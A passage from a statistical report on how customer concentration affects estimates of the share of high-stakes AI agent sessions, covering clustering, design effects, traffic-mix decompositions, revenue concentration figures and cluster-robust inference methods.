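Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from other data and widening the simple intervals by the square root of the design effect. On the concentrated samples, the widened intervals for a simple success rate contained the true value 93% to 98% of the time, but those for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts still missed it up to a quarter of the time. A developer whose traffic comes mainly from five customers would also need evidence from other customers or other periods, because five customers are too few to show much about how widely large customers differ.

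A good fit doesn't show why sessions cluster. Qiu also grouped the problems in the MATH-500 test by subject and difficulty. When each draw took problems from only some of these groups, the formula predicted the extra spread fairly well (a predicted factor of 3.14 and a measured factor of 2.87). The simple intervals were fine when every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulty. Similarly, a high ρ between customers might only reflect differences between industries, such as hosting and translation. In that case, the extra variance would largely disappear if every sample had the same mix of industries.

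Kish's formula was also inaccurate when Qiu's draws included much of the available pool. On GSM-Symbolic, it predicted that ten templates would give 2.77 times the spread of a hundred, but the measured factor was 3.52. The hundred-template draws included a large share of the existing templates, so they varied less than draws from an unlimited pool would. Correcting the formula for this gave 3.49. On SWE-bench Verified, clustering even reduced the error slightly. The spread for 40 tasks from eight repositories was 0.96 times that for 40 tasks drawn at random. Only ten repositories had enough tasks to be eligible, so a draw that included eight of them left little uncertainty about the other two.

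## When clustering matters and when it does not

The argument that concentration makes frequency estimates imprecise has four steps:

1. A few customers account for much of the traffic.
2. Sessions from the same customer resemble each other.
3. A sample full of similar sessions therefore contains less information than its size suggests.
4. So an estimate of p from that sample is imprecise.

The available evidence supports the first two steps, though apparently nobody has measured either one for high-stakes sessions. The weak point is the step from resemblance to lost information. It holds if chance decided which customers entered the sample, or if the analyst wants to describe customers outside the log. Otherwise it fails, however large ρ is. The same data can therefore yield estimates of very different precision, depending on the target population (the set of sessions the estimate describes)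 and how the analyst drew the sample.

### Random sessions from last month's log

In the earlier three-customer example, customer A ran 8,000 of the provider's 10,000 sessions and 800 of its 840 high-stakes ones. If an analyst draws one session at random from the complete log and it is high-stakes, it very probably came from A. A second session drawn from the same customer would then have a 9.6% chance of being high-stakes, compared with 8.4% overall.

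But the analyst draws the next session from the whole log too. Whatever the first session was, the next has an 80% chance of coming from A, so its chance of being high-stakes is still 8.4%. (Strictly, it is 839 in 9,999, because the first session is no longer in the pool.) The draws are independent even though A's sessions are not, so the ordinary variance p(1−p)/n is correct.

This works even though a sample of 1,000 will contain about 800 similar sessions from A. The derivation of the design effect assumed zero covariance between sessions from different customers, which is right when the customers are random draws from a wider population. In a fixed log, p is the average for these particular customers, so if one is above it, others must be below. Weighted by traffic, the deviations from p are +1.28 percentage points for A, −0.96 for B and −0.32 for C, which sum to zero. Pairs of sessions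 from different customers therefore lower the variance by exactly as much as pairs from the same customer raise it.

Applying the design effect to a random sample of sessions makes the interval much too wide. Suppose we sample 1,000 sessions at random from the earlier example of 20 companies with 500 sessions each, where four companies ran only high-stakes sessions. If the estimate is 20%, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 17.5% to 22.5%. With ρ = 1, the design effect would be 50, and the interval would run from 2.5% to 37.5%, which is seven times too wide. The ordinary interval is valid however concentrated the traffic is, even if one company has 99% of it.

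### Whole customers from last month's log

An analyst may instead draw customers at random and read all their sessions, for instance to see how each customer's habits develop. Clustering then matters, even though the analyst is still estimating last month's use, because the estimate depends on which customers happen to be drawn.

Suppose last month's log covers 100,000 sessions from 200 companies, each with 50 developers who ran 10 sessions apiece. Forty companies let agents alter live systems without review, and all their sessions are high-stakes. The other 160 have none, so p is 20%.

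| What the analyst draws at random | Sessions read | Standard error for last month |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sessions | 10,000 | 0.38 points |
| 1,000 developers | 10,000 | 1.2 points |
| 20 companies | 10,000 | 8.5 points |
| 100 companies | 50,000 | 2.8 points |
| The whole log | 100,000 | 0 |

The first three rows use the same log and the same number of sessions, but their standard errors differ by a factor of 22. All the errors are slightly smaller than the formulas for an unlimited population would give, because an analyst who has read a tenth of a finite log is uncertain only about the other nine tenths. Correcting for this multiplies the standard error by √(1−f), where f is the fraction of sessions, developers or companies drawn. For 20 of 200 companies, the correction lowers the standard error from 8.9 points to 8.5.

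When estimating last month's frequency, the analyst should group sessions by the unit that was sampled. In the second row, that unit is the developer, because every company's developers had the same chance of selection, even though the companies set the permissions. Grouping by company is right for questions about companies in general, but it would overstate the error here.

Sampling customers rather than sessions is even riskier when customers differ in size. Suppose one of 1,000 customers has 30% of the traffic and runs only high-stakes sessions, while the other 999 are equal in size and run none. A random sample of 100 customers has a 90% chance of missing the large customer, which gives an estimate of 0%, and a 10% chance of including it, which gives an estimate of about 81%. Neither estimate is near the true 30%. A random sample of 100 sessions would usually give an estimate within nine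 percentage points of the true figure.

Johnston and colleagues estimated the growth in active Codex users from a 3% sample of users. They were counting users, so each user is one observation and clustering isn't a problem. An analyst who used the same sample to estimate a share of sessions would have to group the sessions by user when calculating the standard error. The finite population correction would reduce that error by only about 1.5%, since √0.97 is about 0.985.

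A sample can also be clustered when nobody sampled by customer. If someone picks a few hours at random and reads every session from them, the hours are the clusters, and a server outage during one of them could fill the sample with runs from a single pipeline.

### Next quarter, other providers and new products

If a provider correctly classifies every session in a month, its frequency estimate for that month has no sampling error and needs no interval. The provider still doesn't know next month's frequency.

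Suppose its customers are the 20 equal companies, of which four run only high-stakes sessions and 16 run none. Some companies leave and the same number of new ones replace them, while everyone who stays carries on exactly as before. The provider knows which companies left, and it predicts that 20% of the newcomers will be permissive. That prediction can be wrong in two ways. The 20% comes from only 20 companies, and the particular newcomers may differ from the average by luck. With k newcomers, the variance of the error in the number of permissive companies is

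k × 0.16 + k² × 0.16/20

where the first term is luck and the second is the uncertainty about the 20%. For five newcomers this is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so the typical error is one company in 20, or 5 percentage points:

| Companies replaced | Standard error for next month |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 12.6 points |

The figure in the last row also applies to a prediction about another provider with 20 similar companies. It is larger than the 8.9 points for estimating how companies of this type behave in general, because the other provider's 20 companies also differ from the general average by chance.

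Predicting next month is therefore somewhere between describing a fixed log and describing a new set of customers, depending on turnover. For agents, turnover can be very high. Weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between the start of January and June 2026, so at least four in five of the June users cannot have been weekly users at the start of January. The newcomers also differed from earlier users, since Johnston and colleagues found that use grew fastest outside the original audience of software developers. The calculation above treats newcomers as draws from the same population as existing customers, which this evidence suggests is optimistic.

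For one statistic, turn length, there is close to a full count, because Anthropic measured it across all interactive use of Claude Code. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. Using the October figure for January would have given an estimate that was too low by almost half, even with essentially no sampling error. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, so an earlier figure would have predicted it well. The frequency of high-stakes contexts probably behaves more like the 99.9th percentile than the median, because long unattended runs are part of what makes a session high-stakes.

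Another provider or a new product can also have a different kind of customer, and no standard error accounts for that difference. Anthropic points out that people can test and compare software more easily than most other work, so how programmers supervise agents may not carry over to other fields. A provider that launches an agent for law firms can't learn much about their approval habits from logs of programmers' activity, even if it treats every programmer as a separate cluster.

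The same gap can occur within a single company's data. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a sample of about 250,000 Claude Code conversations that the company analysed for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The conversations came from people on free and personal paid plans who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. The sample excluded business and API customers. If 1% of such a sample were high-stakes, the standard error for these users would be 0.02 percentage points. But if these users ran 40% of all Claude Code sessions, the frequency across all sessions could be anywhere from 0.4% to 60.4%, because the sample would not cover the other 60%.

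### The habit of always clustering

Economists have debated the same question for years, usually about US states rather than customers. A common rule is to compute the standard error with and without clustering and report the clustered one if it is much larger. Abadie, Athey and colleagues argue against this rule in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2022; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023). One of their examples is almost exactly a frequency estimate. A researcher draws people at random from a population and uses the sample average to estimate the population average. People in the same place resemble each other, so the clustered standard error is larger, but the researcher has no reason to use it.

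Most of the paper concerns the effects of treatments, such as the effect of attending college on earnings. There, clustering can also be necessary because whole groups received the same treatment. A frequency estimate involves no treatment, so only the part about sampling applies. It depends on q, the fraction of the population's clusters that the researcher sampled:

variance = q × (variance if every cluster is eligible) + (1−q) × (clustered variance)

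Abadie and colleagues derive this for treatment effects, but the same blend holds for a simple average. If the analyst draws sessions at random from the whole log, every customer is eligible, even if a few small ones happen to contribute no sessions, so q is 1 and the clustered part disappears. If the analyst reads every session from 100 of 200 companies, q is 0.5. The first variance is zero, because reading every session from all 200 would leave no error, and half of the clustered variance remains, which gives the 2.8 points in the table. If the target is all the companies that might ever become customers, q is close to 0 and the clustered variance applies in full.

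An analyst cannot find q by studying the sample. A file of 10,000 sessions drawn session by session from 200 companies could be identical to one drawn by sampling whole companies from a population of thousands. A high ρ is also not enough to justify clustering, because it shows only that clustering would change the standard error.

Clustering without a reason can make standard errors far too large. Abadie and colleagues built an artificial population from census records of 2.6 million people in 52 clusters (the states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico). In one simulation they drew a tenth of the people at random and gave everyone the same chance of treatment. The ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time. The clustered standard errors were about 29 times the actual spread of the estimates, so their intervals were wide enough to contain the true value every time.

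The habit of always clustering has a reasonable defence. Under the older view, the existing US states are one outcome of a process that could have produced others, and the researcher wants to learn about that process. Each imaginary repetition of the study then draws new states as well as new people, so clustering is necessary even with a random sample of individuals. This idea is strange for states, because the US will have the same ones next year, but quite natural for customers, who come and go. Most people who want a frequency estimate want it for a decision about future use. Always clustering therefore gives the wrong standard error for last month's use, but often a better one for next year's.

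Clustering isn't automatically the cautious choice. The guarantee that clustered standard errors won't be too small assumes many clusters of broadly similar size. In another simulation, clustered intervals contained the true value only about 91% of the time, even with 52 clusters. A provider with five dominant customers is much further from those conditions, so its clustered interval may still be too narrow for a forecast.

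### Mistakes that repeat across one customer's sessions

Even with random sampling, concentration can make an estimate of last month's frequency less accurate through repeated labelling errors. A million sessions are too many for people to label, so a model has to do it, and it may make the same mistake on every session from one customer because they all begin with the same system prompt.

Anthropic's labelling model sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. It may have done so when a transcript contained the words of a person who wasn't directing the agent, as when an agent moderates other people's messages. If a moderation pipeline made 5% of all tool calls with nobody watching it, and the model mistook the moderated messages for supervision, the estimated share of calls with human involvement would be 5 percentage points too high, whatever the sample size.

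An analyst could also overestimate p. Anthropic notes that a customer may review an agent's output in a system Anthropic can't see. If a bank did this for every action, all of its sessions would look unsupervised.

Suppose the labelling model wrongly marks 1% of sessions as high-stakes. If the mistakes are independent, they add almost exactly 1 point to an estimate from a large sample, and an analyst who knows the error rate can subtract it. If instead each customer has a 1% chance of having all its sessions wrongly marked, the error still averages about 1 point, but its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × H. For the earlier example with five customers at 5% of traffic each, the standard deviation is 1.1 points. About 95% of the time, the model mislabels none of the five large customers, and the small ones add 0.75 points. The other 5% of the time, it mislabels at least one, and the estimate is too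 high by 5.75 points or more.

A larger sample doesn't reduce this error, and the ordinary standard error doesn't include it. The standard error is correct for the share of sessions the model would label high-stakes, but that share now differs from the true one. A person who read 500 random sessions would probably notice the problem, since about 25 of them would come from a mislabeled customer with 5% of traffic. But Anthropic says that privacy constraints prevented it from manually inspecting the underlying data, so it validated the labels against internal data where it could. Johnston and colleagues similarly checked one of their classifiers against the job titles of a small sample of employees. Over 90% of engineers got the developer label, which suggests that the classifier works well for engineers at OpenAI. Neither check could reveal an outside customer whose system prompt causes the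 model to mislabel sessions.

The question given to the labelling model can also cause repeated mistakes. Anthropic warns in its appendix that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however minor. The company withheld the answers to one question from researchers at Oxford because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading results. These mistakes affect all customers, but probably not equally. If a question about dangerous permissions has no "not applicable" option, for example, it would cause the most errors for customers whose sessions contain little evidence about permissions.

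### Anthropic's interval for tool calls

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy gives the share of API tool calls in each field of work, with a 95% interval of less than 0.5% for every category. The post doesn't state a formula beside this figure. With a sample of about a million calls, the ordinary formula gives a margin of 0.1 percentage points either way for software engineering, which had the largest share at nearly 50%. Smaller categories have smaller margins, so every category is well within the published limit under this formula.

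If the 0.5% is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval, it allows for a design effect of up to 26. Full clustering by customer could easily produce a larger one. With the design effect of about 1,250 from the earlier million-observation example, the margin for software engineering would be 3.5 points. So the published interval very probably treats the calls as independent.

The half-point margin is appropriate for Anthropic's own traffic, even if a few customers make most of the calls, because the calls were a random sample and the question is what share of the API's tool calls belonged to each field in late 2025 and early 2026. The margin is far too small for a reader who applies the same shares to another provider, or to the end of 2026, because the customers would be different.

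The post gives no separate interval for the 0.8% of calls that appeared irreversible. The ordinary formula would give a margin of about 0.02 percentage points, but a single repeated labelling mistake could shift the estimate much more. If one customer made 0.4% of all calls and the model wrongly marked every one as irreversible, the true share would be 0.4%, half the published figure.

Anthropic's chart of how often users interrupt Claude Code covers all interactive use by people who signed up after a certain date. It shows Wilson intervals, which work better than ordinary intervals for small shares. If the data include every turn, there is no sampling error for the intervals to describe. They only make sense as estimates for a wider group, such as future users, and for that purpose turns from the same person can't be treated as independent. For example, 100 experienced users with 200 turns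 each and an interruption rate of 9% would have an ordinary margin of 0.4 points. With a ρ of 0.1 among each user's turns, the margin would be 1.8 points. The 4-point difference from new users, who interrupt in 5% of turns, would still be clear, but a small bend in the curve among the most experienced users might not be.

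## How one customer's change moves the estimate

Even if a provider labels every session correctly, its frequency of high-stakes use can fall by more than half in a month because one customer left. The size of the fall depends on the customer's share of traffic and on how much its frequency of high-stakes use differs from that of the other customers. An analyst who knows both can calculate the effect in advance.

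### When a customer leaves, grows or changes its settings

Suppose a provider has N sessions, and a share p of them are high-stakes. Customer k accounts for a share w_k of the sessions, and a share p_k of its sessions are high-stakes.

1. Customer k runs w_k N sessions, so (1 − w_k)N sessions remain after it leaves.
2. It runs w_k p_k N high-stakes sessions, so (p − w_k p_k)N of those remain.
3. Dividing the second number by the first gives the new frequency:

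frequency after k leaves = (p − w_k p_k)/(1 − w_k)

Take p = 0.8%, w_k = 5% and p_k = 10%. Customer k contributes 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points, so its departure leaves 0.3/0.95, or about 0.32%. If it doubles its volume instead, the frequency becomes (0.8 + 0.5)/1.05, or about 1.24%. The same customer can also stay and change how it supervises its agents. With a million sessions a month, the possibilities look like this:

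| What customer k does | All sessions | High-stakes sessions | Frequency p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 0.80% |
| Leaves | 950,000 | 3,000 | 0.32% |
| Doubles its volume | 1,050,000 | 13,000 | 1.24% |
| Has a person approve every risky action | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.30% |
| Gives all its agents unreviewed access to live systems | 1,000,000 | 53,000 | 5.30% |

A random sample of 100,000 sessions from this log would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.05 percentage points. The customer's departure moves the frequency by nine times that margin, and the change in the last row moves it by nearly ninety times. A single edit to a shared permissions file could cause that last change.

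The formula can also be written as a change:

change when k leaves = w_k (p − p_k)/(1 − w_k)

Removing a customer whose frequency of high-stakes sessions equals the overall frequency, p, doesn't change the estimate, even if that customer has 90% of the traffic. Removing a customer with 5% of the traffic and no high-stakes sessions raises p only from 0.80% to 0.84%. The effects are uneven because p is close to zero. A customer's frequency can be at most 0.8 points below p, but up to 99.2 points above it.

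Outsiders usually don't know p_k. If they know only that p is 0.8% and that the customer has 5% of the traffic, they can narrow the frequency after the customer leaves to between 0% and 0.84%. Any customer whose traffic share is at least p could be the source of every high-stakes session, so the rarer high-stakes use is, the smaller the customer that could account for all of it.

### Share and count

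Now suppose a new customer adds another million sessions to the original million, all from a pipeline that checks whether servers are running, and none of them high-stakes. The provider now has two million sessions but still only 8,000 high-stakes ones, so p halves to 0.4% even though nobody's agents have become safer.

In the formula for expected incidents, N × p × m, the product N × p is the number of high-stakes sessions. The pipeline doesn't change that number, so with a misbehaviour rate m of 2%, there are 160 expected incidents both before and after it arrives. An analyst who multiplies the new p by the old N gets 80. N and p therefore have to cover the same period and count sessions the same way, and a frequency published without the number of sessions can't be turned into an estimate of total risk.

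The share is the right quantity for questions about a single session. For example, a reviewer who reads random sessions will find a high-stakes one about every 125 sessions at 0.8%, and about every 250 at 0.4%. The new pipeline therefore doubles the number of sessions the reviewer has to read to find each high-stakes one.

In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic concluded that agents are used in risky domains "but not yet at scale", because risky actions were a small part of its traffic. But shares are easy to misread as counts, and the number of risky actions could have grown throughout the study while their share stayed the same. Anthropic also warned that these averages can obscure the riskiest deployments, where a single error can be serious.

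A customer that switches providers makes published frequencies even harder to compare. Suppose two identical providers each have a million sessions and a high-stakes frequency of 0.8%, and customer k moves from the first to the second. The first provider's frequency falls to 0.32% and the second's rises to 1.24%, but the two providers together still have 16,000 high-stakes sessions in two million. The customer is running the same agents with the same permissions, so the first provider's lower frequency isn't an overall improvement, though the provider might present it as one.

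Even the count can mislead if customers' agents misbehave at different rates. Suppose k's agent does one well-tested job and misbehaves in 0.5% of its 5,000 high-stakes sessions, while other customers' agents misbehave in 4% of their 3,000. The expected number of incidents is 25 from k and 120 from the rest. If k leaves, the provider loses 62.5% of its high-stakes sessions but only 17% of its expected incidents, because the misbehavior rate m is higher in the remaining sessions than it was on average before.

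### Changed traffic and changed behaviour

When a frequency changes over time, customers may have changed how they use agents, or the traffic may have shifted between customers who behave as they always did. The weighted average p = Σ w_i p_i can be split exactly into these two parts:

change in p = Σ (change in w_i) × (average p_i) + Σ (average w_i) × (change in p_i)

The averages are over the two periods. Multiplying out the right side gives the new w_i p_i minus the old one for each customer, so the split has no remainder. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this split in 1955 to compare rates, such as death rates, between populations with different mixes of ages.

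In this example, the frequency falls from 1.90% to 1.46% between January and February:

| Customer | Traffic share | Own high-stakes share | Effect of traffic | Effect of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | 10% → 5% | 10% → 14% | −0.60 points | +0.30 points |
| Everyone else | 90% → 95% | 1% → 0.8% | +0.05 points | −0.19 points |
| All | | 1.90% → 1.46% | −0.56 points | +0.12 points |

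The estimate fell only because the hosting company's share of traffic shrank. The company now supervises its agents less, which by itself would have raised the estimate. Someone who saw only the two totals would probably conclude that customers had become more careful.

A new customer has no p_i for the earlier period, so its arrival has to count entirely as a change in traffic. The split between behaviour and traffic also depends on how the analyst groups sessions. The hosting company's rise from 10% to 14% counts as behaviour here, but it may have happened only because one of the company's scripts ran more often, in which case a split by script would count it as traffic. Grouping by whoever sets the permissions is again the sensible choice, since "behaviour" then means that a decision-maker changed something or gave agents different work.

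### Claude Code's longest turns

The 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code declined somewhat from mid-January 2026, as the user base doubled. Anthropic suggests that the new mix of users, which is a change in traffic, may have contributed. It also suggests that people returning from the holidays may have replaced hobby projects with more narrowly defined work tasks, which is mostly a change in behaviour. Anthropic thinks a combination of these and other factors is the most likely explanation.

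The published figures allow a rough check on whether the first reason could be enough. If newcomers took half of all turns and never let the agent run for long, the 99.9th percentile for everyone would equal the earlier 99.8th percentile. A Pareto curve through the earlier median of 45 seconds and 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes puts the 99.8th at about 28 minutes. A log-normal curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, puts it at about 34 minutes.

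The real decline seems to have been much smaller. Elsewhere in the same post, Anthropic gives the 99.9th percentile as about 42 minutes. If that was the level after the decline, newcomers with only short turns could have caused it by supplying just 10% to 16% of all turns. So the change in users could easily explain the whole fall, without any change by existing users. The holiday explanation could still be true, and comparing only people who used Claude Code in both periods would help separate the two explanations.

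The number of long turns probably rose during this decline, and that number matters more than the percentile to anyone worried about long unattended runs. If turns doubled along with users while the 99.9th percentile fell from 45 to 42 minutes, the number of turns longer than 42 minutes grew by roughly 70% to 80%.

A growing user base can even hide a change in everyone's behaviour, because new users let the agent run with full automatic approval less often than experienced ones do. Suppose each existing user goes from using full automatic approval in 30% of sessions to 34%, while an equal number of newcomers use it in 20% and run as many sessions. The overall rate falls from 30% to 27%, although existing users have given the agent more freedom. Anthropic makes a similar point about turn length. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed stable, which it says is to be expected when a product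 keeps adding inexperienced users.

Data from a more stable group would be less affected by this problem. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Newcomers are a less likely explanation for this drop, though the company was hiring. Better models could also have reduced the need to intervene.

### Why large customers' changes don't cancel out

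With thousands of customers, increases and decreases might seem likely to balance. Economists long made a similar assumption about firms. If a million firms of equal size each had independent ups and downs of 12% a year, total output would vary by only 12%/√1,000,000, or 0.012%. Booms and recessions would then need causes that affect many firms at once, such as changes in interest rates.

Xavier Gabaix showed in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2011) that this argument fails when firm sizes have a heavy tail, because the largest firms are then too large for the others to offset their changes. He estimated that changes specific to the 100 largest US firms explained about a third of the variation in US output growth.

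The same calculation works for customers. Let s_i be customer i's share of all high-stakes sessions. Suppose each customer's number of these sessions changes independently by a random relative amount with standard deviation σ.

1. Customer i changes the total by s_i times its own relative change, which has a variance of s_i²σ².
2. The changes are independent, so the variances add up to σ² Σ s_i², or σ²H.
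3. Taking the square root gives the typical relative change in the total:

typical change = σ√H

H has to be computed from customers' shares of high-stakes sessions alone. In the example at the start, customer k has 5% of all sessions but 62.5% of the high-stakes ones. If every other customer is tiny, H is 0.0025 for all sessions and 0.39 for high-stakes sessions. With σ = 20%, the total number of sessions typically changes by 1%, and the number of high-stakes sessions by 12.5%. Using shares of all sessions would therefore understate the instability of the high-stakes count by a factor of 12.5.

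| Source of the high-stakes sessions | H | Typical change if σ = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 equal customers | 0.0001 | 0.2% |
| Five customers with 5% each, the rest tiny | 0.0125 | 2.2% |
| One customer with 62.5%, the rest tiny | 0.39 | 12.5% |

This is the typical change in the count. The frequency p also depends on the total number of sessions. If customers grow or shrink without changing how they use agents, a small relative change in p is approximately the sum of each customer's relative change multiplied by (s_i − w_i). For customer k, that factor is 0.625 − 0.05 = 0.575, so p typically changes by 11.5%. A customer with s_i = w_i changes the count but not p, as in the departure formula.

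Adding customers makes the total steadier, but slowly. If customer sizes follow a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.22, having a hundred times as many customers reduces the typical change by a factor of about 2.3, compared with a factor of ten if all customers were the same size.

The most doubtful assumption is that customers change independently, because a new model or a price cut reaches everyone at the same time. If any two customers' changes have correlation c, the typical change becomes σ√(H + c(1 − H)). For the five large customers in the table, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the typical change from 2.2% to 6.7%. Shared causes can therefore matter more than any individual customer, unless one customer is as dominant as k. The formula also assumes the same σ for every customer, but a large company with hundreds of separate teams may well be steadier than a small one with a single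 pipeline.

### How easily large customers can move

Contracts do little to keep customers' use constant. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about $13.1 billion of the company's first-half revenue, roughly 80%, came from enterprise customers who pay for what they use. Much of the revenue has no long-term commitment, and the contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with limited or no notice. Even many of the largest customers have no long-term contract and could reduce or stop their spending, according to Reuters' account of a draft prospectus, relayed by Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

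Anthropic is trying to change this by offering cheaper tokens to companies that sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend. Its contracted future revenue rose 28%, from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September (the later figure is from Sacra). But revenue grew 47% that quarter, and $13.8 billion is less than eleven weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A minimum spend also doesn't commit a company to any particular use, so one that has promised to buy $50 million of tokens can still replace an agent that manages live servers with one that summarises documents.

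Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, shifted much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Spellbook resells a model to its own users, so its decision moved many lawyers' sessions. Cursor, another reseller, has built its own coding model on top of one from the Chinese company Moonshot and can send traffic to that model instead. Sacra notes that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them when a new release changes which model is better for a task.

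Some of this movement is one-way. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) examined more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that when a new capability changes what users can do, they switch models and don't switch back. Losing a customer this way would permanently raise or lower a provider's frequency of high-stakes use.

Most large changes in volume have probably been increases. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, which means that a group of existing customers was spending about nine times as much as the same group had a year earlier. That is growth of about 20% a month. This figure is an average, and σ depends on how much individual customers differ from it. If customer k's volume grew ninefold while everyone else's stayed the same, p would rise from 0.8% to about 3.4%.

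A provider can also remove customers itself. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects stricter enforcement of its rules to affect revenue, though the timing and size are uncertain. Suppose the rule-breaking customers it has identified, some of whom are probably distillers, account for 6% of sessions, in line with their share of revenue. Suppose also that p is 0.8% and Anthropic bans them all. If none of their sessions had a high-stakes label, p would rise to 0.85%. If 10% of their sessions had one, p would fall to 0.21%. The real risk would not have changed if those labels were mistakes.

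### The falling share of Anthropic's five largest customers

Large customers' share of Anthropic's revenue can change quickly. Anthropic added its third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third. According to Sacra, the five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months, and customers outside the top five accounted for 79% in the third quarter, which leaves 21% for the top five.

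Sacra doesn't specify whether these are the same five companies. The 21% could belong to the five largest of the nine months, or to the five largest of the quarter. In the second case, the nine-month five had at most 21% of the quarter's revenue, because no other five customers can have more than the top five. So in either case:

1. The nine-month five brought in 25% of $33.2 billion, or about $8.3 billion.
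2. At most 21% of $17.0 billion, or $3.6 billion, of this came in the third quarter.
3. At least $4.7 billion therefore came in the first half, when total revenue was $16.3 billion.

So their share was at least 29% in the first half and at most 21% in the third quarter. Rounding in the published percentages could change the 29% figure by one or two percentage points.

This could have happened without the five customers cutting back. If they are the same five in both periods, revenue from them rose 50%, from an average of about $2.4 billion a quarter in the first half to $3.6 billion in the third quarter, while revenue from all other customers more than doubled. The five could still have spent less in the third quarter than in the second, but only if they accounted for more than 31% of second-quarter revenue.

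Suppose sessions were proportional to revenue, and 10% of the five customers' sessions were high-stakes, compared with 0.5% of everyone else's. The drop in the five customers' share from 29% to 21% would then have lowered the overall frequency from 3.3% to 2.5%, without any change in behaviour. Meanwhile, the number of high-stakes sessions per quarter would have risen by about 60%.

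## Sampling and estimation methods for concentrated traffic

Analysts have several ways to make an estimate depend less on a few large customers, or at least to show how much it depends on them. Each one has weaknesses when traffic is very concentrated. To compare them, take the earlier provider with a million sessions a month, of which 8,000 are high-stakes, and suppose it has 5,005 customers:

| Customers | Sessions each | High-stakes sessions each |
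|---|---|---|
| Customer k | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 4 other large customers | 50,000 | 0 |
| 200 small customers | 150 | 15 |
| 4,800 small customers | 150 | 0 |

As before, the true frequency is 0.8%, and customer k has 5% of all sessions but 62.5% of the high-stakes ones.

### Resampling whole customers

The cluster bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary if the sample had contained different customers. It has three steps:

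1. From the customers in the sample, draw the same number at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate p from all the sessions of the customers drawn.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Johnston and colleagues used this method to study what people do with Codex. They took a 4% sample of individual and organisational users and calculated the share of each user's requests that went to each task, such as writing or checking code. They then averaged these shares over users and resampled users to get the intervals. This average gives a user with 10,000 requests the same weight as one with ten, so including the heaviest user in the sample hardly changes the estimate.

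It matters a great deal for a share of sessions. A 4% sample of the provider's customers contains about 200 of them and misses customer k 96% of the time:

| Large customers in the sample | Probability | Typical estimate | Typical bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 0.40% | 0.15% to 0.70% |
| One or more, but not k | 14% | 0.15% | 0.04% to 0.6% |
| k | 4% | 6.4% | 0.2% to 8.4% |

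In the first two rows, which cover 96% of samples, the typical interval lies entirely below the true 0.8%. Resampling can't reveal a customer who was never in the sample, no matter how many resamples are run. If k is in the sample, 37% of the resamples leave it out and 26% include it at least twice. The interval then contains the true value but is too wide to be very useful.

### Cluster-robust standard errors

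A cluster-robust standard error uses a formula instead of resampling. Miller's formula, described earlier, is one version. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models*, recommend computing another version, the cluster jackknife, almost all the time. It leaves out each of the G customers in turn and measures how far the estimate moves:

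variance = (G−1)/G × Σ (p without customer i − p)²

If the analyst has the provider's complete log and treats its customers as a sample of all possible customers, the jackknife standard error is 0.49 percentage points, and k accounts for 97% of the variance. The usual 95% interval would run from below zero to about 1.8%.

If the analyst had done this the month before k signed up, the estimate would have been 0.32%, with a standard error of 0.04 points and an interval from 0.24% to 0.40%. The analyst would have found nothing in that log of 5,004 customers to suggest that one new customer could raise the frequency to 0.8%.

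Having thousands of clusters therefore does not guarantee reliable inference. *Cluster-Robust Inference* says that no number of clusters is always enough, although economists sometimes use 50 as a rule of thumb. In favourable cases 20 can be enough, while in bad ones even 200 are too few. In a simulation it describes, one of 201 clusters contained half of the observations, and tests that should have rejected a true hypothesis 5% of the time rejected it nearly 50% of the time. Studies of US company law face about this much concentration, because roughly half of all US incorporations are in Delaware.

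Even in ordinary survey data, cluster sizes can follow a power law with an exponent below 2, where the usual methods fail. *Non-Robustness of the Cluster-Robust Inference* (Sasaki and Wang, 2022) examines a US survey of 4,808 men, grouped by state. California had 629 men, or 13%, and the sizes of the 25 largest groups implied an exponent of 1.76. Several published figures on AI use imply much lower exponents, between about 1.0 and 1.2.

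The intervals miss the true value more often as the exponent falls. In *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023) illustrate this with intervals of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which should miss 5% of the time. These intervals miss 5.3% of the time with an exponent of 1.75, 8.7% with 1.5, and 25% with 1.25. Chiang and colleagues also tested the data behind 31 articles from two leading economics journals, and in 24 of them the tail seemed too heavy for the usual intervals.

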